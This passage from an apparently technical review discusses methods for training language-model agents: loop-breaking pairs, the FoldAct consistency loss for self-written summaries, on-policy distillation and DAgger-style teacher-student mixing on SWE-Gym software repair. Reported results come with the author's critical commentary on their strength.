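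Chen and colleagues trained agents on pairs of calls from the agents' own runs. The bad example in each pair is a repeated call, and the good example is the first later call in the same run that broke the loop. The method requires no teacher or reward. It cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely moved, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so the 8B model's loops seem to have been largely a symptom of runs that were failing anyway. In Qwen3-32B, the same method cut loops from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%.

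Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, studied how self-written summaries affect training. After each summary, their search agent sees only the original question and the summary. If the summary omits a fact, the next action and the next summary both start without it. Reinforcement learning adds another feedback loop, because each weight update changes the summaries and therefore the inputs for the next update.

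Their remedy penalises the difference between the model's predictions with the summary and with the full history, which the trainer keeps on file:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{0:t})\big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the shortened context and $h_{0:t}$ the complete one. Without this term, Qwen-2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive output after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. With it, training stayed stable, but each step took about 934 seconds instead of 98.

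Shao and colleagues argue that summaries break reinforcement learning's assumption that observations don't depend on the policy. This overstates the case, since any policy influences what it observes next. Summaries are unusual because the model's own text replaces the evidence, so a later step can't check the summary against what happened. The collapse appears to come from a single training run, and the final scores differ less than the training curves do. On one question-answering test, 29.5% of answers were exactly correct with the extra term and 26.7% without it. On another, the figures were 29.0% with it and 29.2% without.

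### On-policy distillation

DAgger needs an expert that can respond to any history the learner produces. A language-model teacher can do this, because it can read the student's transcript and continue it. On-policy distillation uses the teacher slightly differently:

1. The student works on a task by itself, and the trainer saves the transcript.
2. A frozen teacher reads the transcript. At every token the student wrote, it computes its own probabilities for the next token, given everything before it, mistakes included.
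3. The trainer adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student starts new tasks.

In the standard version, the loss at a history $s$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)\big].$$

The loss is large when the student often writes text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The teacher only scores the student's actions, whereas in DAgger it would supply its own. Computing the loss requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models generally don't release.

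Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, and Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab published a widely used version in 2025. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher has a demonstration of the answer in its prompt, while the student sees only the question. Qwen-2.5-7B solved all the examples in a tool-use test with the demonstration and 42% without it. Training on the student's own responses preserved its earlier skills better than supervised fine-tuning did. However, these tasks mostly involve a single response, so a mistake has little time to spread.

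In long tasks, the teacher's judgement can also become unreliable. UCB's formula works on any record of pulls, but a language model may not know how to continue a transcript full of another model's mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher assigns lower probability to the student's words, grew steadily along the transcript, and that longer training didn't fix it. This is one of the few direct signs of growth with position in a language-model agent, but it doesn't show whether the student was getting worse or the teacher was becoming less reliable.

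Several 2026 methods try to limit the damage. In the one that measured perplexity, the teacher takes some of the turns early in training and hands them over to the student on a schedule. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) proposes applying the teacher's signal selectively, weighted by how far to trust it. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces a student's turn before it runs, depending on an estimate of how far it departs from the teacher. In *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026), the student finishes the task from paired continuations, and the outcomes determine whether to strengthen the teacher's signal at that turn. This addresses the problem in the car-and-cliff example, where a large disagreement with the teacher may be harmless and a small one fatal.

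### DAgger for software agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared these training methods on software repair. Each task gives the agent a code repository and a description of a problem from GitHub. The agent searches files, edits code and submits a patch, which succeeds if it passes the tests. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. They trained on up to 2,338 tasks from a collection called SWE-Gym, using five methods:

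- Supervised fine-tuning used 684 teacher transcripts whose patches had passed the tests.
- Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. It ran on a subset of 293 tasks.
- On-policy distillation let the student take every turn.
- The DAgger-style method tossed a weighted coin before each turn to decide whether the teacher or the student would act. The teacher supplied the target at every turn, whoever acted. The teacher's share of turns was 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three.
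- The "student first" method let the student act for up to 40 turns and the teacher finish, again with the teacher's actions as targets.

The last three methods ran for five rounds of 512 tasks. Unlike the original DAgger, the new version trains on each round's batch and doesn't keep the earlier ones. The share of tasks solved was:

| Training | 4B, 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
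|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student first, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

SWE-bench Verified is a separate set of human-checked problems, 466 of which ran in the researchers' setup. On these, the DAgger-style method beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 tasks. The standard error of each difference would be nearly 3 points if the two methods' results were independent, so neither lead is conclusive by itself, but seeing a lead at both sizes makes it more credible. The reinforcement learning result is weak evidence about that method in general, because the method had far fewer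 tasks and a small model seldom solves any of them at first.

The reason for the DAgger-style method's advantage is less certain than the ranking itself. In the last three rounds of training, the student took only 40% of the turns, so it had about a one in 9,500 chance of taking ten in a row from a given point, whereas it takes every turn when it runs by itself. The student-first method trains on much longer stretches of the student's own behaviour and did slightly worse. The benefit may come largely from showing the student short departures and expert recoveries, much as noise does, and from keeping the runs productive enough to learn from. Early on-policy distillation runs were less productive. After about 3,000 training samples, that method solved 9% of the held-out tasks, compared with 12% for the DAgger-style method.

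Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the student's next-token probabilities diverged from the teacher's. They let each version of the 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks and computed the average divergence on the student's own transcripts. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With both methods that mixed in teacher turns, it stayed near 0.10 after the first drop.

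They interpret the rise as covariate shift, but it could also be ordinary overfitting to 684 transcripts. Measuring the divergence on fresh teacher transcripts would help to rule this out, because if it rose there too, the student would be getting worse at imitation in general. The measure also averages over all positions in a transcript, so a student that disagrees slightly with its teacher throughout could get the same score as one that starts well and then diverges sharply.
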